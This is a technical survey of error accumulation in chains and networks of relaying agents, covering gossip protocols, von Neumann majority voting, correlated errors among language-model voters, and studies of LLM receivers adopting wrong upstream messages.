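The pull limit assumes that each agent looks at one display per round. *Fast and Robust Information Spreading in the Noisy PULL Model* (D'Archivio, Korman and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each agent looks at h displays per round, and gives protocols that finish in on the order of (n/h) log n rounds at a constant noise level. If every agent reads all n displays each round, this is on the order of log n rounds. Each agent still reads on the order of n log n displays in total, but in fewer rounds.

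Their simplest protocol uses one-bit messages to recover the source's answer. First, every agent except the source displays no, and everyone counts how often they see yes. Then those agents all display yes, and everyone counts how often they see no. Misreadings of the other agents contribute equally to both counts, so any systematic difference comes from the source. With a thousand agents, δ = 0.2 and a source that says yes, agents see yes 20.06% of the time in the first period and no 20.00% of the time in the second. Each agent guesses the answer from this slight difference, and majority votes then increase the share of correct guesses.

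D'Archivio and colleagues make each agent's first guess depend only on its own observations, not on other agents' guesses. Errors in the first guesses are therefore independent, which makes the later majority votes reliable. In simulations, the constants in their time formulas were small, about 2 and 3 for the two main protocols.

### More than two answers

*Noisy Rumor Spreading and Plurality Consensus* (Fraigniaud and Natale, 2015) extends the push protocol from two possible answers to any fixed number. Agents still need only on the order of log n/ε² rounds, provided that noise preserves the lead of the most common answer. Noise that is equally likely to change an answer into any of the others meets this condition. The paper leaves open the case in which the number of answers grows with the population.

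Errors that favor certain answers can reverse the ranking, even if every answer is more likely than not to arrive intact. Fraigniaud and Natale show this with three answers. In a substation version of their example, the utility's study is "not started", "under way" or "finished", and relays tend to overstate its progress. They change "not started" to "under way" 40% of the time, and "under way" to "finished" 40% of the time. Suppose 55% of agents hold the right answer, "not started", and the other 45% hold "under way".

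| Answer | Agents that hold it | Messages that state it |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 55% | 33% |
| Under way | 45% | 49% |
| Finished | 0% | 18% |

A recipient that takes the most common answer will choose "under way". Larger samples make this mistake more certain, unless the recipient knows the error pattern and corrects for it.

The same problem can arise with two answers. Suppose relays change "no" to "yes" 25% of the time and "yes" to "no" 15% of the time, for an average flip rate of 20%. If 51% of agents correctly hold "no", only 45.6% of messages will carry that answer, and majority votes will spread the wrong one. The right answer survives only if more than about 58% of agents start with it. In a large population, the push protocol's first stage leaves the right answer with a much smaller majority than that, so the protocol depends heavily on errors being symmetric.

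### What carries over to AI agents

How far these theorems apply to language models depends on which of their assumptions an AI system shares.

When agents send each other addressed messages, the system resembles the push model, because software delivers messages reliably and the recipient can be certain that someone sent one. A shared board where every agent must keep an entry is closer to the pull model, but software can reliably show that an entry is empty. The pull model's problem returns if a form requires every agent to fill in the status of the utility's study and agents that haven't seen the filing guess. Designers can avoid this by letting agents leave the field blank or write "not known", provided that readers don't treat either as an answer.

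Waiting before forwarding also makes sense for AI agents, since it lets them compare several messages and keeps paths short. The benefit depends on the flip rate, δ. At δ = 0.001, a message is still right 99% of the time after ten hops, so waiting helps little. At δ = 0.2, gossip among a thousand agents takes on the order of 77,000 messages, ignoring constant factors, and each message may require a call to a language model. Software can send an exact copy of the filing to all thousand agents with a thousand messages, so gossip is useful mainly when the source can't reach everyone directly.

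Sources are easier to mark reliably among AI agents than among ants. Software can store the author's name outside the text that models rewrite, so that no relay garbles it by accident, though preventing deliberate forgery also requires authentication. A phrase such as "according to the utility" inside the message offers much less protection because a relay can drop or invent it, like the noisy bit that means "I am a source".

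Other assumptions of the models are too pessimistic for AI systems. Messages between language models can be much longer than one bit, so an agent can quote the sentence in the filing that supports its answer. Agents usually have fixed names and addresses, so a recipient can question the same sender again. The pull limit applies only when encounters are random and every part of the communication is noisy, and most AI systems meet neither condition. For example, the limit does not apply to a shared board with the utility's filing pinned in a known place.

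Independent noise is the assumption most likely to be too optimistic. A thousand copies of one model may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Majority sampling amplifies whichever answer is most common in the messages, so it would spread their shared mistake to the remaining agents as efficiently as a correct answer.

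## Redundant copies and majority votes

In gossip, relays collect copies of a message through random encounters. A developer who controls how relays are connected can create copies deliberately. One relay can read its input several times, or several relays can run in parallel, each reading the outputs of several predecessors. Both methods require extra model calls, but only parallel relays can stop errors from building up over successive hops.

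### Reading the same message again

Suppose a relay misreads the status of the utility's study 4% of the time, and writes the opposite of what it concluded 1% of the time. Together these errors reverse the status at about 4.9% of hops. If the relay reads the message three times and goes with the majority, it draws the wrong conclusion only when at least two readings are wrong, which happens about 0.5% of the time if the errors are independent. Extra readings do not reduce the writing errors, which still occur 1% of the time.

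| Method | Flip rate per hop | Right after 20 hops | Right after 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 4.9% | 56% | 50% |
| Majority of three readings | 1.5% | 78% | 53% |
| Perfect reading | 1.0% | 83% | 57% |

In *Probabilistic Logics* (1952), John von Neumann asked how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. He noted that a machine's output can't be more reliable than the last component that produces it. This limit applies at every hop in a chain of relays, because each relay produces the input for the next.

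### Three inputs and one vote

To outvote a writing error, the next relay needs messages from several relays. Von Neumann analyzed a component that receives three versions of the same bit, takes the majority, and then reverses the result with probability w. Suppose each input is wrong with probability u, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3u²(1 − u), and all three with probability u³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3u² − 2u³, and the output is wrong with probability

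u′ = w + (1 − 2w)(3u² − 2u³).

If three such outputs feed another component, the same formula gives the next error rate. With w = 0.05 and correct inputs at the start, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.7%, then to 5.8%, and settles at 5.9%. With w = 0.2, it rises from 20% to 26%, then to 30%, and keeps climbing toward 50%.

Setting u′ equal to u gives the error rates that can persist. One of them is always 1/2. A lower one exists only if w is below 1/6:

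u = ½(1 − √((1 − 6w)/(1 − 2w))).

Below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error rate at a fixed level for any number of steps. At 1/6 or above, the bit is eventually lost, as in a chain without votes.

To keep the three inputs independent, von Neumann first used three complete copies of everything that came before each vote, so 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion copies of the original bit. He called this procedure impractical and turned to bundles, in which many lines carry the same message and the message is read from how many are on. Components take majority votes among lines of the bundle, and a scrambling step separates lines that came from the same component, because those lines are always right or wrong together. With enough lines, the chance that the whole bundle fails can be made as small as desired, since no single component determines the result.

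### Layers of relays

A group of parallel relays can serve as such a bundle. In *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018) arrange relays in layers. The relays in the first layer read the source, and each later relay reads d randomly chosen messages from the layer before and writes the majority answer. Every reading passes through a binary symmetric channel with flip rate δ, but the vote is error-free.

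The threshold for three inputs follows from a layer's lead L, the share of its messages that are right minus the share that are wrong. Noisy reading shrinks the lead to M = (1 − 2δ)L, exactly as in a chain. The majority vote then enlarges it to

(3M − M³)/2,

which is the expression 3u² − 2u³ rewritten in terms of leads. When the lead is small, M³ is negligible, so each layer multiplies the lead by 1.5(1 − 2δ). This factor is above 1 only if δ is below 1/6. In other words, a vote of three adds at most half to the lead, so the lead can recover only if noise removes less than a third of it.

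The lead L stops changing when L² = (1 − 6δ)/(1 − 2δ)³. A single relay in a very deep layer is then wrong with probability (1 − L)/2.

| Flip rate δ | Long-run error of one relay | Error after one more noisy reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 23% | 31% |
| 16% | 32% | 38% |
| Above 16.7% | 50% | 50% |

At δ = 0.05, a relay in such a network is wrong about 1% of the time at any depth, while the end of a 20-hop chain is wrong 44% of the time. The planner also has to read the final message, and if that reading is as noisy as the others, the planner is wrong 5.9% of the time. Von Neumann's component with w = 0.05 has the same error rate. Makur and colleagues show that both models alternate between voting and adding noise, and differ only in which comes last.

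A language model relay can err both when it reads a message and when it writes one. The threshold then depends only on the combined flip rate. A relay that misreads 4% of the time and miswrites 1% of the time would settle at an error rate of about 1.9% if it worked in wide layers and took the majority vote of three copies.

### How wide the layers must be

These long-run figures assume layers wide enough that the share of wrong messages stays close to its expected value. In a narrow layer, the majority can be wrong by chance, and later layers preserve a wrong majority as reliably as a right one. If each layer has three relays, each relay reads all three predecessors, and δ is 0.05, a relay is right about 98% of the time after 20 layers, 92% after 100, and 60% after 1,000. Three relays per layer would be enough for most agent systems, but any fixed number eventually fails as the number of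 layers grows.

Makur and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, layer k needs only on the order of log k relays. The chance that a layer's majority is wrong by accident falls exponentially with the number of relays in it, so this slow growth is enough to limit the total risk over all layers.

A width of order log k is also necessary. In the coin-toss version of a noisy hop, each link has probability 2δ of replacing its bit with a random one. In a layer of n relays with d inputs each, all dn links do this with probability (2δ)<sup>dn</sup>, and the layer then contains no information about the source. If each layer k has at most log k/(d log(1/(2δ))) relays, this probability is at least 1/k. The sum of 1/k over all layers is infinite, so such a layer is certain to occur eventually.

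Trees need far more agents than the layered network because the layered network's relays correct errors along the way. At δ = 0.05, a tree has to grow by at least 23% per level to stay above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which means more than a billion leaves after 100 hops.

### More inputs per relay

Reading more messages raises the flip rate that a network can tolerate. For d inputs, the majority threshold is

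δ = 1/2 − 2<sup>d−2</sup>/(m × C(d, m)),

where m is d/2 rounded up and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m inputs out of d. The table compares this threshold with a limit that applies to every possible rule for combining inputs.

| Inputs per relay | Majority threshold | Limit for any rule | Long-run error of one relay at δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.211 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.276 | 4.4% |
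| 7 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.6% |

If relays break ties at random, an even number of inputs is no better than the odd number just below it, so a vote of four is right exactly as often as a vote of three. A majority vote is therefore no use with two inputs, but Makur and colleagues found another rule that preserves information when δ is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Relays in one layer write "yes" only if both inputs are yes, and relays in the next layer write "yes" if either input is.

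The limit in the third column comes from Evans and Schulman's *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (1999). It is

δ = 1/2 − 1/(2√d),

the Kesten–Stigum formula with fan-in in place of fan-out. The information bound for trees carries over, with paths in place of leaves. If layer k has n relays, nd<sup>k</sup> paths lead to it from the source, so the whole layer carries at most

n(d(1 − 2δ)²)<sup>k</sup>

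bits. Above the limit, d(1 − 2δ)² is less than 1, and the information vanishes unless the layers grow exponentially. Unger traces an earlier and weaker limit, 1/2 − 1/(2d), to Pippenger and Feder.

There is strong evidence that no cleverer rule works between the majority threshold and this limit. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) credits Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas (circuits where each component's output goes to only one other component) whose components have three inputs. Evans and Schulman found the exact threshold for every odd number of inputs in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (2003). Makur and colleagues use these results to show that, in their random networks with an odd number of inputs, no rule lets a reader of a single relay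 learn anything in the long run once δ reaches the majority threshold. They conjecture the same for a reader of a whole layer when layers are only of order log k wide.

In these theorems, as in those for trees, recovering the source's bit is "possible" if a reader's error rate stays below 1/2 by some fixed margin at every depth. A network with three inputs per relay and δ = 0.16 meets this standard, although each relay is wrong about a third of the time. Polling a wide layer gives a more accurate answer, but errors from the first few narrow layers can still be permanent. A developer who wants dependable answers therefore needs a flip rate well below the threshold and several relays that read the source directly.

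### Voting at every step of a million-step task

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of voting with language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the previous move and the current position of all disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The task was thus a relay chain of more than a million hops, in which each hop also updated the message.

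At every step, MAKER drew answers from GPT-4.1 mini until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, taking a single answer per step would lead to about 1,000 errors over the whole task. Requiring a lead of two votes (k = 2) gives a 35% chance of no errors, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, and the system finished without an error.

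The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s log s. As in the layered networks, the logarithm appears because the risk at each step has to shrink as the number of steps increases. Three votes per step come to more than three million model calls. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the paper, gives the cost as about $3,500. Nearly all of this paid for the first three votes at each step, since few steps needed more.

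Stopping early can also save money in an ordinary vote. *EMS* (2026) asks models one after another and stops once the remaining answers can't change the majority. If five models are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, this takes about 3.2 calls on average instead of five.

MAKER also rejected answers longer than 750 tokens, because answers longer than about 700 were wrong roughly 10% of the time. It rejected badly formatted answers too. An earlier version had tried to repair them, but with repair, far more steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes than independent errors would produce. Bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had also gone wrong.

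One step still needed 18 votes. The model often read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be the top disk instead of disk 2. Answers with this mistake agreed on the wrong move, but some put the moved disk at the front of its new list and others at the end. The exact-match rule counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

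Several features of the puzzle made this success easier. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model had to follow instructions rather than find a solution. Each step had exactly one right answer, and a program could compare answers character by character. The next call needed only the position of the disks, so messages stayed short and the error rate did not rise as the puzzle grew. Small steps also helped. If each call made ten moves, two answers would match only if all ten moves did, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

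Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which agents multiplied large numbers without a fixed strategy. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the parts, and others voted on the proposals and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Unlike many tasks, however, multiplication has a single right answer.

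### What a vote depends on

Voting is harder when correct answers can differ in form, since two correct programs or two correct summaries of a filing seldom match line by line. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five answers raised scores by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. Relays can avoid this problem by voting on separate facts, such as the substation's capacity and the status of the study, rather than on whole paragraphs. A format with fixed keys makes these facts easy to compare.

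Omissions need a different rule, which is to accept a figure if any relay reports it. If three relays each omit the capacity 5% of the time, independently, all three omit it only once in 8,000 cases, so the reader will almost always have it. But this rule also accepts anything that one relay invented.

The right answer must also be more common than any particular wrong one. *DIANOIA* found that voting lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 70.0% to 56.7%, and attributes the drop to problems that the model usually got wrong. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems, but voting does lower accuracy when a model usually makes the same mistake. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority of five answers is right only 16% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer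 can win the vote with a 30% share.

When answers don't match or the model is usually wrong, checks can replace votes. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model tasks as many small claims connected by checks. In their example, each step of a proof has its own checker, and further checks test whether groups of steps fit together. When a group passes, every step in it is correct, including any whose own checker gave no verdict. They assume that agents and checks may fail to answer but never give a wrong answer. Many practical checks don't meet this assumption. For example, checking that a 38-megawatt facility fits within a substation's capacity would not catch a change to 40 megawatts, or even 400, if the capacity were higher still.

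Whatever counts the votes must also be reliable. In MAKER, ordinary software compared the answers, counted them and passed on the winner, so no step ended with a language model. Many agent systems instead ask a model to merge several reports. If three reports are each independently wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If the model merging them misreports the majority 1% of the time, the error rate rises to 1.7%.

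*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) shows how a component without voting can undo the benefit of voting elsewhere. In the experiment, language models computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, in 196 dependent steps. Worker models computed each operation three times and returned the majority value, while a single driver model tracked the intermediate results without a vote. When a run failed, the driver had nearly always carried a value forward incorrectly. Correcting every worker's arithmetic did not fix those runs.

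The calculations assume that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. With an error rate near one in 1,000, each run would have had only about ten errors, so the test rules out strong overlap but could have missed a few unusually difficult steps, like the one that later needed 18 votes. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error after a vote stays below w + 3u, which is more than the error u of a single input, so errors could accumulate from one vote to the next.

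## When copies share the same mistakes

A majority vote removes errors that relays make independently, because they seldom make the same mistake. Correlated errors are ones that several relays tend to make together, so their copies are not independent evidence. Suppose 15 relays each misreport the status of the utility's study 5% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is practically never wrong. But if 4% of filings contain a sentence that every relay misreads, the majority is wrong at least 4% of the time, and adding a hundred relays would not lower that rate.

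Shared mistakes also build up from hop to hop. If all the relays in a layer misread the status together 1% of the time, independently of other layers, no later vote can detect the error. Even the widest network then does no better than a single chain with a flip rate of 1%, which is right 83% of the time after 20 hops.

### The effective number of voters

A formula from survey statistics expresses correlation as a loss of voters. Score each of N relays 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each is wrong with probability p, every score has variance v = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two relays' scores, so that their covariance is ρv. The average of the N scores then has variance

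(Nv + N(N − 1)ρv)/N² = v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For n independent relays, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of relays is 15/8, or fewer than two. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it would stay below two even with a million relays.

The formula describes the variance of the share of wrong votes, not the probability that the majority is wrong. For example, two systems can have the same effective number if each has 15 relays that are individually wrong 20% of the time, with ρ = 0.5. In the first system, all the relays give the same answer on a random half of the questions and err independently on the other half. The majority is wrong about 10% of the time. In the second system, a third of the questions are hard. Each relay gets a hard question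 wrong 60% of the time and never errs on the rest. The majority is wrong 26% of the time, which is more often than a single relay.

### A floor under the majority's error

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) calculates an error probability by assuming that the models' errors share a hidden cause. Each model gets a score for each question and errs when that score falls below a cutoff. The score combines a part common to all models, which is low when a question confuses all of them, with a part specific to each model. In a large group the specific parts balance out but the common part remains, so most models err together whenever the common part is low enough.

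In symbols, model j has the score

Z<sub>j</sub> = √ρ<sub>L</sub> U + √(1 − ρ<sub>L</sub>) ξ<sub>j</sub>,

where the common part U and the private part ξ<sub>j</sub> are independent standard normal variables. The latent correlation ρ<sub>L</sub> is the correlation between two models' scores, which is higher than the correlation between their errors. For models that err 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33.

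Let ε be each model's error rate and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The cutoff is then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ε). In an unlimited group, more than half the models are wrong exactly when √ρ<sub>L</sub> U is below the cutoff, which has probability

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ε)/√ρ<sub>L</sub>).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the votes can get below this floor. Li and Hai (2026) derive the same floor for majority voting in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

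| Latent correlation | Floor if each model errs 20% of the time | Floor if each model errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% | 4.1% |

The last two correlations are averages from Turkmen and colleagues, who measured 0.55 for medical questions and 0.90 for judging whether film reviews were positive. At 0.90, an unlimited number of models would be barely more reliable than one.

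### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

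When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the other leaderboard. If each had picked a wrong option at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Counting only the questions both got wrong prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually right.

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared architecture added 7.6.

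Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern, because two models that give the true answer would both be marked wrong and appear to share an error. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that on problems asking for rough numerical estimates, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when they excluded questions with implausible reference answers. The remaining correlation was substantial.

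*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905.

Correlation is only part of the reason for that gap. The models' own scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and when every vote counts equally, the weak models can outvote the strong ones. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 98.7%. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" more than its vote reveals.

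*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used models of more similar ability. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a task similar to checking a relay's message against its source. Their effective number of votes was 2.18. The majority agreed with the most common human answer on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have agreed on about 94%. People disagreed more about some items than others, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

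Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they looked. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, their shared answer was right 90.9% of the time. A planner that treats nine matching reports as nearly certain would be wrong in about one of every 11 such cases.

### When wrong answers scatter

If wrong answers are spread over many values, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. Suppose relays correctly report the substation's capacity as 40 megawatts 30% of the time and otherwise give one of 14 wrong figures, each 5% of the time. In 100 independent reports, about 30 will give the correct figure and about five will give each wrong one, so a plurality vote, which picks the most common answer, will almost certainly be right.

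Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that as one model answers the same question more times, the plurality vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Adding votes therefore makes the chance of a wrong result fall exponentially if that answer is right, but makes the error more certain if it is wrong. They treat the answers to any one question as independent, and errors are correlated across questions only because some questions are harder for the model than others.

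In their experiments with 13 open models, wrong answers seldom varied enough for a larger vote to help much. Going from two agents to 30 raised plurality accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on tests of mathematics and knowledge. Most of the models answered before reasoning. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the team grew from one agent to 30, so the prompt may partly explain the small gains elsewhere.

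Relays that get a yes-or-no fact wrong all give the same wrong answer, because there is only one. Wrong copies of a capacity figure can differ widely, unless something such as a misplaced decimal point in the filing leads relays to the same wrong value.

When the most common answer is wrong, better ways of counting votes help little. In Kohli's tests, methods that weight judges by accuracy or estimate their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare the agents' reasoning where it diverged. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this method chose the right answer 65% of the time. It works only if agents pass on their reasoning along with their answers.

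### Which kinds of diversity help

Running the same model again often improves decisions very little. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the losses from bad decisions. The correlation between pairs of open models from different families averaged about 0.6.

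Repeated sampling worked much better in MAKER, the puzzle-solving system of Meyerson and colleagues, where every step that failed in one of two test runs succeeded in the other. MAKER's errors were mostly rare slips in following a fixed procedure, whereas a model asked whether a program is correct tends to give the same answer each time. A developer can tell which kind of error a relay makes by running it several times on the same messages and checking whether its mistakes recur.

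Random variation in the wording or sampling of answers may not help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one model, its errors became less correlated, but the accuracy of the plurality vote did not change because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

Varying the prompt has also had little effect. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) took a vote of eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the system solved 39.3 problems on average. With three different mixtures of problem-solving strategies, it solved 40, 40 and 38, all within normal variation between runs. Most of the alternative prompts did worse when used alone, which offset any benefit from their variety.

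Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared giving agents different personas, such as "expert mathematician", with giving them different models. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3% across seven tests. Matching that score took eight agents with different personas, four with different models, or two with both. The study used three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the sixteen-agent baseline is the average of three single-model teams rather than the score of the best one.

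On the science questions in that study, personas made the agents' texts more varied than a mixture of models did. But personas raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the mixture raised it by 2.5. Agents can explain the same mistake in different words, so a developer should compare their errors rather than their prose.

The evidence is less clear on whether models from different developers share fewer errors than models from the same developer. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after accounting for ability and task, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied numerical estimates. In the Colombian test, models with similar scores gave similar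 answers regardless of developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found similar results in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where models judged which of two responses was better. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Pairs of leading models from different developers were about as correlated as pairs from one developer. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

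Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but majority accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone scored 93.3%, although their effective number was just 1.41. Weaker voters can make different mistakes because they make more of them, so a low correlation between voters' mistakes is useful only if the voters are accurate enough.

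In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, whether a mixture beat its strongest member depended on the type of task. On mathematics and knowledge questions, a mixture of five different models scored 83.2%, while its strongest member alone scored 86.8%. On numerical estimates, a mixture of five small models had a smaller error than any of its members. Their earlier study, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), tested several ways of arranging debates among agents. None raised the limit on the effective number of voters, but mixing model families did.

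A mixed group can still give one model family too much weight. If seven of nine relays run versions of the same model, the other two cannot outvote them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting within each family first, then among the families. Its analysis assumes that each family is right more often than not and that errors are more correlated within families than between them.

### The same model or the same message

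The experiments above gave every voter the same question and varied the model, the prompt or the sampling. In a relay network, copies can also share mistakes because they descend from the same message, as when every branch of a tree starts from one summary. Suppose the summary gets the study's status wrong 5% of the time, and 15 relays then read it, each independently misreporting it 5% of the time. Measured against the filing, their reports have an error correlation of about 0.45 and an effective number of about two. Their majority is wrong about 5% of the time, almost always because the summary was wrong.

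Changing the models would not lower that 5%, because a relay from any developer will faithfully repeat a false summary. Giving each relay the filing itself would remove the shared summary error. But if all the relays run the same model, they may still misread the same ambiguous sentence in the filing. Using different models or adding a second document with different wording is then more promising.

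Developers also need different methods to detect the two causes. They can detect mistakes that come from a shared model by giving the relays messages with known contents and comparing their errors. This test doesn't show whether the relays relied on a shared summary, so developers also need a record of which message each relay read. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds shared document collections and tools to the common causes, and argues that reliable aggregation requires knowing where each piece of evidence came from. If three models from three companies all report 40 megawatts but worked from the same summary, they have supplied only one reading of the filing.

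## How false messages are adopted and spread

In the copying chains, relays kept a planted false name because they had nothing to check it against. Experiments also show that agents sometimes give up a correct answer they have evidence for because another agent's message contradicts it. A planner that has the utility's filing should be able to reject a message that misstates the substation's capacity, but it may not. How far the false answer spreads depends on how many agents read each message and how they weigh it against the others.

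### Giving up a correct answer

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single handoff between two agents. The upstream agent wrote down its reasoning and its answer to a question. The receiver got the same question and the evidence needed to answer it, such as Wikipedia passages or the structure of a database. The researchers kept this evidence fixed and compared the receiver's answers when they hid the upstream message, showed it, or reversed its conclusion. They tested five receivers from different developers on five sets of tasks. Three sets required combining several facts, one tested reading comprehension, and one required database queries.

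A question counted as solvable if the receiver answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without the message. Of 2,667 such cases, the receivers got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message. This error rate ranged from 1.5% to 32% across the 25 combinations of receiver and task.

The average understates the effect of a false message, because it includes many questions that the upstream agent had answered correctly. In a separate test on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, Gong and colleagues looked only at cases where the message was wrong and the receiver could answer correctly without it. GPT-4o mini gave up its correct answer in 27% of these cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 16%, and Kimi K2.6 in 4%.

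Receivers copied most of these errors from the message. In an audit of 82 lost answers, 77 receivers had switched to the message's wrong answer. If the message had merely confused them, their errors would have varied more.

Messages also helped receivers answer questions they could not answer alone. With messages, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 29 of the 53 questions in one set that it could not answer alone, and it lost only 1 of the 67 that it could. For receivers that had the evidence, gains and losses nearly canceled out, with an average effect of −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3). Even a message with a wrong conclusion could help, because its reasoning sometimes contained the right answer. On another set, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6, the upstream agent, raised accuracy by 19 points on questions the receiver couldn't solve alone and lowered it by 23 points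 on questions it could.

### What makes the receiver switch

The receivers' answers followed the message's conclusion. On HotpotQA questions that the upstream agent had answered correctly, accuracy was 91% without the message, 96% with it, and 57% with its conclusion reversed. Reversing a conclusion also required rewriting much of the reasoning, so Gong and colleagues ran a stricter test that changed only the answer and at most one sentence. This smaller edit had a clear effect in four of nine combinations of receiver and task. GPT-4o mini lost 12 of 48 correct answers on one question set, but the edit had almost no effect on database queries.

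Receivers do not seem to switch answers out of deference to a teammate. The table shows how often they gave up a correct HotpotQA answer when the prompt described the same wrong message in different ways.

| Description of the message | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| From a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| From an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
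| No source given | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the four descriptions was statistically significant. For Kimi, each percentage is based on only three to six lost answers, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

Receivers that answered from the evidence first and saw the message afterward still benefited from correct messages, but wrong ones still led them away from the evidence, so reading order didn't explain the errors. A second look at the question wasn't enough to cause them either. In a test where every receiver reviewed its answer, with or without a message, GPT-4o mini lost 34 correct answers to wrong messages and gained 5.

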